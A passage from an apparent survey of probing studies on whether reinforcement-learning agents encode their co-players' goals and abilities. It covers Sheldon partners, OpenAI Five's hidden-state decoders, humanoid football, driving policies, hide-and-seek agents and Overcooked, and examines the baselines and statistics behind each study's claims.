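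Some of the accuracy may come from the agent's own plan rather than from information about the co-players. The agent's own destination was generally easier to decode than the others', and in a successful episode the three destinations differ, so a readout that finds the agent's own landmark can rule it out for the other two. If the readout identifies this landmark with probability p, guesses between the remaining ones, and makes evenly spread errors, it names a co-player's landmark correctly with probability (1 + p)/4. This is 45% when p is 80% and 50% when p is 100%. The agent's own plan could therefore provide accuracy close to the lower end of the 50–70% range, but the upper end requires information about the others.

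A nonlinear probe on the observation would help interpret these results. By the data-processing inequality, a good enough probe on the 14 input numbers could do at least as well as any readout from the first hidden layer. If it reached about 70%, the layer would contain, in linear form, nearly everything the snapshot reveals about destinations. If it reached 90%, the agent would have discarded much of that information or stored it in a form that a linear readout can't recover.

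Neither result would show whether the readout relies on a co-player's intention or only on the positions of agents and landmarks. Distinguishing these would also require a simple baseline rule, such as "each agent goes to its nearest landmark", and a test on episodes where that rule fails. If the readout still predicted that a co-player would choose a more distant landmark, the hidden layer would reflect something about how partners choose, for example that they give way to a closer agent.

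These agents cannot distinguish between two co-players in the same place with different targets, because both produce the same observation and therefore the same hidden state. At best, the hidden layer contains an expectation of what familiar partners do from such positions. Matiisen and colleagues accept that critics may find this far from reading intentions, but they regard it as a building block for more complex forms, which may require memory.

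### Partners with a fixed target

Matiisen and colleagues also tested whether the agents could adapt to unfamiliar partners by pairing one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes straight to its own fixed landmark. The trained agent then has to cover the remaining landmark.

The table shows the results for one ordinary training run, without shuffling. The first number in each cell is the share of the original team's successful episodes in which the agent covered that landmark. The second number is the success rate when the Sheldons left the agent only that landmark.

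| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

The original team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. With two Sheldons, the agents succeeded more often than this when their favourite landmark was free, but success fell to 2–5% when the free landmark was one they almost never used.

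A trained agent paired with two Sheldons hardly needs to infer their intentions. The Sheldons soon reach their landmarks, and from then on the agent observes two occupied landmarks and a free one. During training, however, its partners had nearly always left its favourite landmark free, so it had little reason to learn to check whether that landmark was occupied.

Shuffling fixed most of the problem, and agents trained this way had similar success rates with trained partners and with Sheldons. Agents that shared a single network did better with Sheldons than the ordinary agents did, but much worse with each other. A third method trained several alternative networks for each position in the team, so that every agent met more varied partners. This improved play among trained agents but did not help with Sheldons, perhaps because all the networks for each position still learned the same favourite.

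The 2–5% success rates come from ordinary agents, while the 50–70% decoding accuracy comes from agents trained with shuffling, which adapted to Sheldons fairly well. Nobody fitted a readout to the ordinary agents while they were failing beside Sheldons, so it is unclear whether their hidden layers encoded the free landmark. The results therefore don't show that agents can represent where their partners are going and still fail to act on it.

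### Decoding the future in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight on a map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, and usually has to destroy a series of defensive towers first. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play this game. Five copies of one recurrent network, with the same weights, control one hero each. Each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing what its team can see and acts 7.5 times a second. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public.

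Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small neural networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from the agent's hidden state. Some decoders predict "team objectives", meaning when the agent's own hero will help destroy an enemy building, so these predictions are about the agent itself rather than its teammates. Others predict what opponents will do, namely "enemy objectives", in which the opponents destroy one of the team's own buildings.

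The labels for these predictions are hard to obtain. OpenAI Five was trained on slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, and a tower may fall long after a slice has ended. Raiman and colleagues therefore computed the labels backwards in time, with the rule

y_t = max(γ·y_{t+1}, x_t), where γ = 1 − 1/900

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. An event T steps away has the label γᵀ, which is close to 1 if the event is imminent and 0.37 if it is 900 steps (two minutes) away.

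Suppose a tower will fall in 60 seconds, or 450 steps. The correct label is γ⁴⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The current slice covers only the next 256 steps, so it ends 194 steps before the fall. The procedure uses the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the unknown label. An accurate decoder outputs γ¹⁹⁴, or about 0.81. Discounting this over 256 steps multiplies it by 0.75, which gives the correct label of 0.61. But if the decoder outputs only 0.40 at the end of the slice, the label at the start will be 0.30. Labels for events more than 34 seconds away therefore depend on how accurate the decoder already is.

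The decoder's output combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.47 could mean that a tower will certainly fall in 90 seconds, or that it has a 61% chance of falling in 30 seconds. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against treating these outputs as calibrated probabilities. They also explain that training the building decoders did not change the agent's network, so these decoders did not create the information they found. Training the win-probability decoder did change the network slightly.

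Raiman and colleagues tested decoders for successive versions of the agent on 1,000 self-play games. They turned each output into a yes-or-no prediction with a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. They scored the predictions by recall, the share of actual events that the decoder predicts, and by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are correct). The decoders predicted team objectives best at around version 10,000, while their predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Raiman and colleagues also recorded the earliest moment at which the decoder correctly predicted each event. They report evidence that the agents plan 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and that events could be predicted earlier for agents that had trained longer.

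The later improvement for enemy objectives might mean that the agent took longer to learn what its opponents would do than to form its own plans. But the F1 score also depends on how common the events are. If a building falls within the relevant period in 30% of cases, a decoder that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 46%. At 50% of cases, the same decoder reaches 67%. Agents play differently as they improve, so changes in the games could have raised or lowered the scores even if the hidden state contained no more information than before.

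The earliest correct prediction tends to overstate foresight. Suppose a decoder predicts at random, on 1% of steps, that a tower will fall. In the 90 seconds before a tower falls, its first such prediction will come after 13 seconds on average, and would count as correct 77 seconds in advance. A decoder with a good F1 score is unlikely to be this random, but even a fairly accurate one will produce some false alarms, and those that happen to precede an event will make its foresight look longer than it is.

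In the first game against OG, two of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower, and the decoder increasingly predicted that they would help destroy it. When human players arrived to defend the tower, the heroes retreated and the predictions fell to zero. In the second game, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base until a defender came. The agent's plans, as far as the decoder could recover them, therefore depended on opponents who were present. But the predictions fell only after defenders appeared, so these cases provide no evidence that the agent foresaw their arrival.

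### What the decoders could have worked out themselves

The decoders used by Raiman and colleagues have several layers, so they can do calculations of their own. The agent's hidden state probably retains the health of each tower and the positions of nearby heroes. From these, a decoder could learn to predict that a badly damaged tower with three attackers and no defenders will soon fall. In that case, the decoder would be making the forecast, and the agent might represent only the current situation.

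Raiman and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to train the same kind of decoder on current and recent raw observations. Their comparison between versions of the agent partly makes up for this, because decoders of the same design did worse on the hidden states of less experienced agents. Training must have made the hidden state more useful for prediction, unless the games themselves became more predictable. But it could have done so by preserving health and positions more accurately, leaving the decoder to make the predictions from them.

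A baseline also has to include everything the agent can see. In the Indian rummy study discussed earlier, Mohan did compare the probe for the opponent's hidden cards with card counting, which rules out cards that are visibly elsewhere. The probe reached an AUC of 74.4%, 3.4 points higher than card counting. Its 13 top-ranked cards also included more of the opponent's actual hand, 47.2% against about 37%. Mohan attributes the gain to what the network learned from the opponent's draws and discards. But simple card counting ignores which cards the opponent took from the open pile, so a probe on the network's full input might close some or all of the gap.

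### Opponents with the same weights

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. This makes its forecasts of enemy objectives harder to interpret, because an agent that meets a copy of itself already has, in its own weights, a complete description of how its opponent behaves. The probability that the opponent takes action a, given the ego agent's hidden state h, can be written as

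P(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) π(a | s)

where s is everything the opponent has seen so far and π is the opponent's policy. In general, the ego agent would have to learn both terms in the sum. In self-play against the current version, π is its own policy, and the only unknown is what the opponent has seen.

The five heroes on a team share what they can see, so their copies of the network receive nearly identical observations, apart from an input that indicates which hero each one controls. An agent could therefore predict a teammate by working out what it would do if it controlled that hero. Berner and colleagues found several attacks in which the decoders for all five heroes correctly predicted that their hero would take part. This agreement may not reflect a shared plan, because copies of one network with nearly the same input would often agree without representing each other's plans.

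Raileanu and colleagues built agents that use their own policy in this way, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI Five does so internally. It may instead have learned which situations usually come before losing a tower. Either method works when the opponent is a copy of the agent, and neither requires information about the particular opponent.

A similar idea appears in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), which tests how well pairs of language-model agents, in the roles of a human and a robot, predict each other's actions. It suggests that an agent predicts its partner's next action by considering what it would do itself. The study also separates predicting an action from recognising one that is already happening. Accuracy in naming the type of action was 16 percentage points lower when only the partner's next action counted as correct than when either the current or the next action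 counted. This is a relative drop of 36.5%, so over a third of the apparent success at prediction came from recognising what the partner was already doing. Decoders for Dota 2 have the same problem when an attack on a tower has already begun.

The games against humans could show how much of OpenAI Five's knowledge carries over to players who are not copies of it. Raiman and colleagues measured the accuracy of their decoders only in self-play and used the games against OG as illustrations. About five minutes into the first game, OG killed several of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the predicted probability of winning dropped. Berner and colleagues describe the losses as unexpected, which hints at a limit, though a single surprise is weak evidence. OpenAI also had thousands of games against the public, including 42 defeats by 29 different teams. One could run the decoders for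 enemy objectives on these games and compare their AUC with the AUC in self-play. AUC would be a better choice than F1 because OpenAI Five probably lost far fewer buildings to the public than to itself. A much lower AUC against the public would suggest that the agent had mainly learned to predict copies of itself.

### Football with a baseline

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), a later study, included the baseline that is missing for Dota 2. It trained simulated humanoids to play football in teams of two. The players first learned to move by imitating recordings of humans, then practised skills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played full matches in a population of 16 agents. Teammates are always copies of the same agent, so the problem of identical weights applies to them here too. But each player has its own view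 of the pitch and has to observe its teammate from the outside.

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict yes-or-no facts from the recurrent network's hidden state. They also trained probes to predict the same facts from the raw observations of five consecutive steps, so that these probes could estimate velocities. The table shows some of the results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. Chance is 50%.

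| Fact | Raw observations | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate is closest to the ball | 62% | 84% |
| Opponent is closest to the ball | 62% | 80% |
| Opponent is in the agent's own half | 57% | 74% |
| Opponent is intercepting the ball | 71% | 79% |
| Teammate is on the ground | 87% | 79% |
| Opponent is on the ground | 85% | 68% |

Linear probes predicted most facts more accurately from the hidden state than from the input. But "closest to the ball" is again a comparison of distances, which a linear probe cannot make from raw coordinates, so the hidden state could give better results without representing what the other players intend. All the scores may be too high because the researchers randomly split individual time steps, only 30 milliseconds apart, between the training and test sets.

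The last two rows of the table show that an agent can also lose information about its co-players. Probes could tell whether an opponent had fallen over more easily from the input than from the hidden state. A nonlinear probe on the hidden state did hardly better, at 69%, so the information was probably missing, not just stored in a more complicated form. Liu and colleagues suggest that these facts matter less for the agent's behaviour. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to prevent such losses by training the hidden state to predict teammates' future movements and rewards. Its rationale is that an agent trained on reward alone may overlook information about teammates that does not directly affect its own reward.

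Liu and colleagues also used the hidden state to predict facts about the future. Predictions from stronger players' hidden states were more accurate, both among five agents from one population and across populations trained by different methods. However, they averaged the accuracy over all the facts, including those about the agent itself and the ball, so the result does not show that stronger players are better at predicting others. Weak players often stumble and lose the ball, which may make their games harder to predict from any source. Predicting the same future facts from the raw observations would have shown whether this was the reason, but they report that baseline only for facts about the present.

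### Where other cars will be

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to predict where another vehicle would be one, two, three and four seconds later, as one of 64 cells in a grid around the agent's own car. It compared probes on the networks of several driving policies with a baseline probe on the raw input. One of the policies was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator built on recorded traffic. This policy receives only the current time step, so the probe on its network and the probe on its input had access to the same information.

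Probes on the network scored higher than probes on the input, and for the policy trained by reinforcement learning, this advantage stayed about the same from one second ahead to four. That policy's lead over one trained to imitate human drivers shrank as both trained on more scenes. Jeon and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning policy gradually put more emphasis on planning its own route. Better driving therefore did not always come with predictions of other cars that were easier for probes to read.

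Across the policies, the gains over the input came mainly from simple movements, such as driving straight ahead. One can predict these fairly well from a car's position and speed without knowing where the driver wants to go. The driver's intention matters more when a car might turn. Jeon and colleagues gave the most detailed breakdown by type of movement for the imitation policy, and its gains on turns were much smaller.

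The researchers also examined what the probes detected in the four seconds before a collision. For both policies, the signal for the nearby vehicle became strong mainly in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The policy trained by reinforcement learning rarely collided, so its data are sparse. Collisions are also a biased sample, because a policy that predicts a dangerous vehicle early will usually avoid it. Measuring how often the predictions come in time would require running the same analysis on near misses.

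## What hide-and-seek agents encode about their pursuer

A hider has to account for what its pursuer can see, which depends on more than where the pursuer is. A seeker may be close by but facing away, or far off with a clear view. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained agents to escape from a seeker, then used probes to test whether the agents' networks encoded that the seeker could see them. In most cases they did, but the hiders that survived longest were not the ones whose networks encoded it best.

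### A hider and a scripted seeker

The game takes place in a simulated square room, 14 units wide, with obstacles. Both players have a 120-degree field of view and start each episode facing each other, sometimes with an obstacle between them. The hider receives a first-person image and can move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stand still. It moves at 2 units a second and the seeker at 1.5. An episode ends when the two collide or after 1,000 steps. The hider earns 0.001 for each step it survives and loses 1 if the seeker catches it.

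The seeker follows fixed rules and does not learn. If it sees the hider, it moves towards it. Otherwise it goes to where it last saw the hider, and if the hider is no longer there, it tours a fixed series of waypoints. The hider's network has convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and it has no memory.

Chen and colleagues trained this basic hider and six variants. One variant moves at 1 unit a second, slower than the seeker, and another can accelerate beyond the normal speed. A third faces a seeker that wanders at random until it sees the hider, and a fourth faces the same random seeker on maps where the number and positions of the obstacles change. The remaining two, one with normal speed and one that can accelerate, receive a visibility reward, which adds 0.001 at each step when the seeker does not see them and subtracts 0.001 when it does. The survival reward brings the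 total to 0.002 for a hidden step and zero for a visible one.

After training, the researchers fitted logistic regression probes to each network's mid-level activations. One probe predicted whether the seeker was in the hider's view, and another predicted self-visibility, meaning whether the hider was in the seeker's view. They fitted the same probes to untrained networks. The table lists the hiders by average survival and gives the margins over the untrained network in percentage points.

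| Hider | Steps survived | Seeker in view | Margin | Self-visibility | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 526 | 89.7% | 16.8 | 77.9% | 17.8 |
| Basic | 500 | 90.8% | 14.0 | 75.2% | 10.8 |
| Faster, visibility reward | 406 | 78.1% | 5.9 | 63.2% | 3.2 |
| Random seeker and maps | 291 | 95.9% | 16.8 | 95.0% | 23.8 |
| Random seeker | 277 | 96.4% | 18.6 | 94.6% | 29.7 |
| Visibility reward | 236 | 95.8% | 18.3 | 94.9% | 28.8 |
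| Slower | 73 | 83.5% | 5.2 | 81.1% | 12.2 |

Untrained hiders survived for 35 to 48 steps on average. All seven improved with training, although the slower hider gained only 27 steps and escaped capture in about 1% of episodes. The ranking of the best hiders is uncertain because each figure comes from about 100 episodes. The faster hider survived slightly longer on average than the basic one but escaped capture less often, in 34% of episodes compared with 45%.

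All seven trained networks also beat their untrained counterparts on both questions. The smallest margin, 3.2 points, may be due to chance. All but one of the accuracies Chen and colleagues report are whole multiples of 1/1,200, which suggests that they used 1,200 test images. With that many, two equally good probes can easily differ by 3 points. The other margins for self-visibility are too large to be explained by chance.

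### Does a handicap improve the features?

Self-visibility was most decodable in the networks of three hiders that survived for 236 to 291 steps, while decoding accuracy for the three longest survivors was between 63% and 78%. Chen and colleagues plotted self-visibility accuracy against survival time and fitted a parabola, which peaks at intermediate survival. They conclude that a moderate handicap is good for learning. In their account, a fast hider can wait until the seeker comes close and then flee, which requires little information about the scene. A hider with a moderate weakness has to learn more about its surroundings, and one with a severe weakness learns little.

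The idea is plausible, since training on reward does little to make a network encode what its policy does not need. But the parabola is weak evidence for it. A parabola fitted by least squares to the seven values in the table accounts for 39% of the variation in self-visibility accuracy. It would account for about 33% on average even if accuracy were unrelated to survival time, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit some of the random variation in seven points. Using the margin over the untrained network instead of the raw accuracy lowers the figure to 30%. Accuracy should also fall among the longest survivors, but it rises from 63% at 406 steps to 75% at 500 and 78% at 526.

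The slower, basic and faster hiders give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in speed. The margin for self-visibility is largest for the faster hider, which also survived longest. The margin for detecting the seeker rises with speed, from 5.2 to 14.0 to 16.8 points. Among these three hiders, there is no sign that an advantage makes the features worse.

The evidence comes mainly from the faster hider with the visibility reward. At normal speed, adding this reward raised the margin for self-visibility from 10.8 to 28.8 points. For the faster hider, it lowered the margin from 17.8 to 3.2. Speed may reverse the effect of the reward, but Chen and colleagues report only one network for each variant, and this one may have turned out badly. Several training runs of each variant would show how much the margins vary by chance.

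Survival time is also a poor measure of a hider's strength when the games differ. The hider facing the random seeker has the same speed and reward as the basic hider, but survives for less time because its opponent behaves differently. A hider can encode safe routes in its weights if the seeker follows a fixed routine on a fixed map. A wandering seeker can turn up anywhere, so the hider has more to gain from checking whether the seeker is in view and which way it is facing. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that these variants encourage the hider to pay more attention to the seeker. The seeker's unpredictability may therefore have improved the hider's features more than the hider's weakness did.

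The visibility reward also complicates the comparison because it depends on the same fact as the self-visibility label, although Chen and colleagues stress that they did not use the probes' labels during learning. A high score from a network trained with this reward is no more surprising than finding that the capture-the-flag agents encode flag events that earned them points. The hider with the random seeker is more informative because it reached a similar margin when rewarded only for survival.

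The untrained networks scored between 60% and 71% on self-visibility, depending on the variant. They all have the same design, so the differences must come from the images, the random weights, or both. If Chen and colleagues took the images for each probe from that variant's own games, some probes had an easier task than others. Subtracting the untrained score only partly corrects for this, because that score does not measure how well the best possible probe could have done on the same images. Running all seven trained networks on the same images would have made their scores comparable.

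### What one image reveals about the seeker's view

Chen and colleagues write that the agent learns to recognise the predator's perspective. A network without memory can do this only in a quite limited sense.

When the hider can see the seeker, no obstacle stands between them, so the seeker sees the hider whenever it faces within 60 degrees of the hider's direction. To encode whether the seeker can see the hider, the hider's network has to distinguish a seeker that is turned towards the hider from one that is turned away. It can do this from the seeker's appearance if the seeker looks different from the front and the back.

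When the seeker is out of view, the hider's image shows only walls and obstacles. A hider running away therefore receives the same image whether the seeker behind it is watching or has lost track of it. Its activations are also the same, so no probe can distinguish the two cases. At best, the activations can reflect how often the seeker is watching in such places.

This limit may explain some of the lower scores. Chen and colleagues found that the basic hider typically turns its back on the seeker and runs, so it is often in full view of a seeker that it cannot see. Its image may then contain little evidence about whether the seeker is watching. The probe on the hider's network detected the seeker with 91% accuracy but predicted self-visibility with only 75%. The network might have scored low on self-visibility even if it had extracted everything relevant from the images.

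In the variant with the random seeker, the two scores were almost the same, at 96.4% and 94.6%. The self-visibility probe may have been detecting only whether the seeker was in view, which would predict both results well if the players mostly see each other at the same moments.

The trained network probably encoded more than the seeker's presence, such as which way the seeker was facing or whether the hider was close behind a wall. The evidence is a rough estimate based on the untrained network, which scored 77.8% for detecting the seeker and 64.9% for self-visibility. If the two questions had had the same answer on almost every image, the same probe weights would have worked for both, and the scores would have been close. The 13-point gap implies that the answers differed on at least about 13% of the images. Perfect detection of the seeker would then give the right answer about self-visibility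 on at most about 87% of them, well below the trained network's 94.6%. This estimate assumes that both probes used the same images, which Chen and colleagues do not specify.

Such a hider encodes the seeker's viewpoint at most in the sense that its activations separate images in which the seeker is likely to see the hider from images in which the seeker is not. The network can do this without encoding what the room looks like from the seeker's position.

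The hiders of Chen and colleagues also cannot keep track of what the seeker believes, because they remember neither the map nor where the seeker was a moment ago. The scripted seeker has something like a belief, since it goes to the place where it last saw the hider. A hider with memory could exploit this by slipping away after the seeker loses sight of it, and researchers could then probe the hider's hidden state for the place where the seeker will look. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the captures to their hiders' lack of memory.

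### Following the seeker from behind

Chen and colleagues also analysed the hiders' behaviour by running each one for 50,000 steps and recording whether it could see the seeker, whether it could see an obstacle and whether the seeker could see it. They compared how often each combination occurred with how often it occurred for an untrained hider, and counted how often the hiders switched between combinations.

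The slower hider spent much of its time with an obstacle in view while neither player could see the other, which suggests that it used the obstacles for cover. The faster hider moved towards the seeker while facing it, then retreated when the seeker came too close. With the visibility reward, however, the faster hider was the most likely of all the variants to go from neither player seeing the other to only the hider seeing the seeker. Chen and colleagues show it watching the seeker from behind.

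This seems to require information about which way the seeker is facing, yet the probes did worst on this network. The network may encode the direction in a layer that the researchers did not probe, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Or the hider may not need the information. The seeker visits fixed waypoints on a fixed map, so a fast hider could learn a route that stays behind the seeker and follow it by looking at the walls.

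One could test directly whether the hider's behaviour depends on the seeker's direction by turning the seeker around in the hider's image, without changing anything else, and checking whether the hider retreats. Chen and colleagues write that recognising its own visibility enables the agent to hide robustly, but they report no such intervention. Their results show that a hider with a low probe score can still seem well informed in its behaviour. A high score does not guarantee success either, since the hider with the visibility reward and normal speed had one of the highest scores but avoided capture in only 19% of episodes.

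### OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

The best-known hide-and-seek agents come from another 2019 study, which OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* summarises. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of hiders and seekers in a world with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders get a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. The rewards therefore depend directly on who can see whom, as they partly do for Chen and colleagues' hiders with the visibility reward. During a preparation phase before each game, the seekers cannot move and no agent gets any reward.

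Unlike the scripted seeker, these seekers also learned. Both teams trained by self-play, and each improvement by one side gave the other a new problem to solve. The researchers counted six successive strategies and counterstrategies. Hiders learned to build shelters, seekers learned to use ramps to get over obstacles, and hiders then learned to defend against the ramps.

A hider that secures the ramps before the seekers can move may be following a habit learned in training, without any information about what its current opponents will do. Hiders that left the ramps alone lost more often over many training games, so training could have reinforced securing them. One could test this by pairing the hiders with seekers that never use ramps and checking whether the hiders stop securing them. Even if they did not stop within a game, their weights would still encode something about seekers in general.

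OpenAI measured these strategies by observing the agents' behavior, and also proposed a set of transfer tests. In each test, an agent trained on hide-and-seek continues training on a new task. The researchers compare its progress with that of an agent trained from scratch and one trained to explore unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agent did slightly better on many of the tasks. OpenAI suggests that the agent's skills were represented in an entangled form that was difficult to adapt.

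The tests are meant to measure the quality of an agent's representations or skills, but only indirectly, because an agent can do badly on a new task even when its hidden state contains the relevant information. OpenAI reports no probes of the agents' internal activity, so the study is evidence of what hiders and seekers can learn to do to each other, but not of what they encode about each other during a game.

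These agents would be good subjects for such probes. They receive data about the objects and players in their line of sight, rather than images, and each agent has its own memory. A hider could therefore encode where a seeker has gone after the seeker disappears behind a wall, which Chen and colleagues' hiders could not do.

Training may give hide-and-seek agents less reason to encode their pursuer than capture-the-flag agents had to encode other players. In capture-the-flag, the value function gave the agent a reason to encode what other players were doing. In hide-and-seek, the value function may use the positions of players the agent cannot see, so the agent's memory would not have to supply them. The information could still help a hider choose where to run.

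### Hiding objects from another player

Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) probed their agents extensively in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*. Their game, called cache, takes place in realistic simulated homes. One agent explores a room and hides an object, such as a cup or a tomato. A seeker then has up to 500 steps to find it, and the hider wins only if the seeker fails.

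The researchers introduce hiding games as a setting for studying perspective taking, secret keeping and the understanding of false beliefs. Their probes cover other matters. Some tested whether the part of the network that processes single images encodes things like the distance and orientation of surfaces. Four further tests concerned the recurrent part:

- whether an object that the hider had just moved was inside or behind another object, which a linear probe predicted with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the next best method;
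- where an object was while it moved along behind a pile of books, with 64% against 59.6%;
- whether the seeker had seen the hidden object before turning away from it;
- whether the agent's previous view contained more free space than its present one, with about 85% accuracy.

The baselines included a recurrent network with random weights, an agent trained only to find objects, and the joined image features of the last four steps. For free space, these image features did nearly as well as the trained agent's hidden state. The researchers explain that the probe only has to estimate the free space in each of the last two images and compare the two estimates.

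None of these tests measures whether an agent represents the other player. The test of the seeker's earlier view comes closest, because the seeker had to remember an object that was out of sight. For comparison, Weihs and colleagues replayed the same movements with the object invisible throughout. They also found that a seeker that had seen the object was more likely to turn back towards it. The difference was small, at 0.08 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 52%. But the seeker could remember the object without any information about who hid it or why.

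Untrained hiders usually drop the object very close to where they started, which is also where the seeker starts. Seekers trained for a million episodes appeared slightly worse at finding these objects than untrained seekers. Weihs and colleagues suggest that the trained seekers had learned not to expect an object hidden so close to the start. If so, this expectation came from training against better hiders, and the seekers need not have estimated during the game which hider they were facing.

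### A simulated seeker inside the hider

Weihs and colleagues built a model of the seeker into the hider in cache. They argue that there is little evidence that standard recurrent networks can do the multi-step reasoning that perspective taking requires. The model is a separate module, a "mental" seeker that searches through the hider's own map of the room.

After exploring, the hider scores the places it has visited and selects the five best, along with five random ones. For each place, it considers three ways of hiding the object there, and the mental seeker carries out 50 simulated searches for each way, or 1,500 in total. The hider then chooses a place with probability proportional to e^(0.04μ), where μ is the average number of steps the mental seeker needs to find an object hidden from that place. This makes the hider about 2.7 times as likely to choose a place that takes 25 steps longer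 to search.

The mental seeker is an explicit agent model in the strict sense. It learns from finished games by following the path the real seeker took, and at each step training adjusts it to match the probabilities that the real seeker's policy gives for the next action. These probabilities are internal to the real seeker, and an ordinary opponent could observe only the action.

Finding information about the seeker in this module would therefore not show what hiding teaches an agent. It would be more interesting to probe the hider's ordinary hidden state for where the seeker will look, both in this agent and in one trained without the module. Weihs and colleagues report neither test, and they do not compare how well the hider plays with and without its mental seeker. In the rooms used for training, human players found 77% of the objects the agent hid and 80% of those other people hid, so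 the complete system hides objects about as well as people do there. In unfamiliar rooms, people found 90% of the agent's objects. These results do not show how much the simulated searches contribute.

### Later pursuers

Some later hiding and pursuit systems also have information about the opponent built in. *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) returned to visual hide-and-seek with a robot system that learns long-term visual prediction to infer what another robot can see and predict what it will do. The hiders of 2019 were not explicitly trained to do either.

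*Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (2023) goes further in training a robot to chase another. It first trains a "teacher" policy that receives the evader's future path. An encoder compresses this path into eight numbers, meant to capture things like the direction of the evader's goal or the kind of policy it follows. A real robot cannot know the path in advance, so the teacher is useful only in simulation. Because the teacher's input already contains the evader's plans, a probe on the eight numbers could only show which aspects of those plans the encoder preserves.

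In *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025), a pursuer decides at each step whether to request the evader's true position. If it does not, an opponent-modelling module estimates the position, and the pursuer acts on this estimate, the last position it observed and the time since that observation. After each request, the module learns from the difference between its estimate and the true position. This training on the opponent's position gives the pursuer an estimate of where an unseen opponent has gone, which the memoryless hiders of 2019 lacked.

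## Encoding how able a partner is

A hider can often see where its pursuer is, but a cook in Overcooked has to infer over time how able its partner is. In a NeurIPS 2025 study, Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether and under what conditions agents rewarded for soup come to encode their partner's ability.

### A partner with two speeds

In this version of Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen of at most five by five tiles. The two subtasks are preparing, which means putting ingredients into a pot, and serving, which means fetching a bowl, filling it with soup and delivering it. The partner has a separate, frozen network for each subtask. Partners differ in how many steps they wait between actions in each subtask. A partner that waits two steps when preparing and eight when serving acts three or four times as often when preparing as when serving.

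The ego agent has an extra action that sets which subtask the partner works on, so it can give the partner the subtask the partner does faster and do the other one itself. The ego agent always waits two steps between its own actions. The researchers tuned this delay to make the partner's ability matter, because faster ego agents settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner. Slower ones struggled to learn at all.

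The ego agent's network is a gated recurrent unit with 128 units. In simplified form, it updates its hidden state as

hₜ = (1 − u) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + u ⊙ cₜ

where cₜ is a candidate state computed from the new observation and the old hidden state, u contains a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors unit by unit. A unit whose u stays near zero keeps its value for many steps, so the network could hold a running estimate of the partner's speed.

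Training lasted 15 million steps, in games of 400 steps. During the first 5 million steps, the agent earned the reward for soup plus a shrinking bonus for putting onions in the pot and for cooking a soup with the right ingredients.

Mon-Williams and colleagues drew the partners' waiting times from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. Because 2 and 3 are on both lists, four of the 25 possible pairs of test times could also have occurred in training. All partners use the same two subtask networks, so an unfamiliar partner differs from the familiar ones only in its pace. This is a narrower difference than a new strategy would be, but pace is harder to observe than the destinations of the "Sheldon" agents, which soon stood on their landmarks.

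### Who met whom, and who was in charge

The researchers compared agents that had the same kind of recurrent network but different training. The main agent trained with varied partners and set their subtask. A second agent also set the subtask but trained with only one partner. A third trained with varied partners but could not direct them. The researchers also included a memoryless network, but only to compare performance.

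In tests with eight combinations of partner speeds in five kitchen layouts, the main agent delivered more soup than the single-partner agent and the memoryless one. It also divided the work better. The faster a partner was at preparing relative to serving, the more time the agent had that partner spend preparing. For each layout, the researchers trained five copies of an agent and kept the one with the highest return, so the results reflect the best of five training runs rather than a typical run.

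They then recorded each recurrent agent playing 20 games with each of 46 partners in each layout, or 920 games per agent and layout. Each linear probe predicted the partner's speed at one of the two subtasks. The researchers fitted new probes for successive times in the game and scored them by a "distance-aware" accuracy, which presumably gives partial credit for near misses.

At the start of the game, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three agents, but to different levels.

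| Agent | Partners in training | Sets the partner's subtask | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Varied | Yes | Highest |
| Single-partner agent | One | Yes | Intermediate |
| Agent without influence | Varied | No | Lowest |

The single-partner agent serves as a control. It never trained with partners of different speeds, so it had no reason to learn to distinguish them. Yet a probe can partly decode partner speed from its hidden state, perhaps because any recurrent network keeps traces of recent events. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the main agent can therefore be evidence that training with varied partners taught the network to encode ability. The researchers report no probe on an untrained network, which would have shown how large these traces are without any learning.

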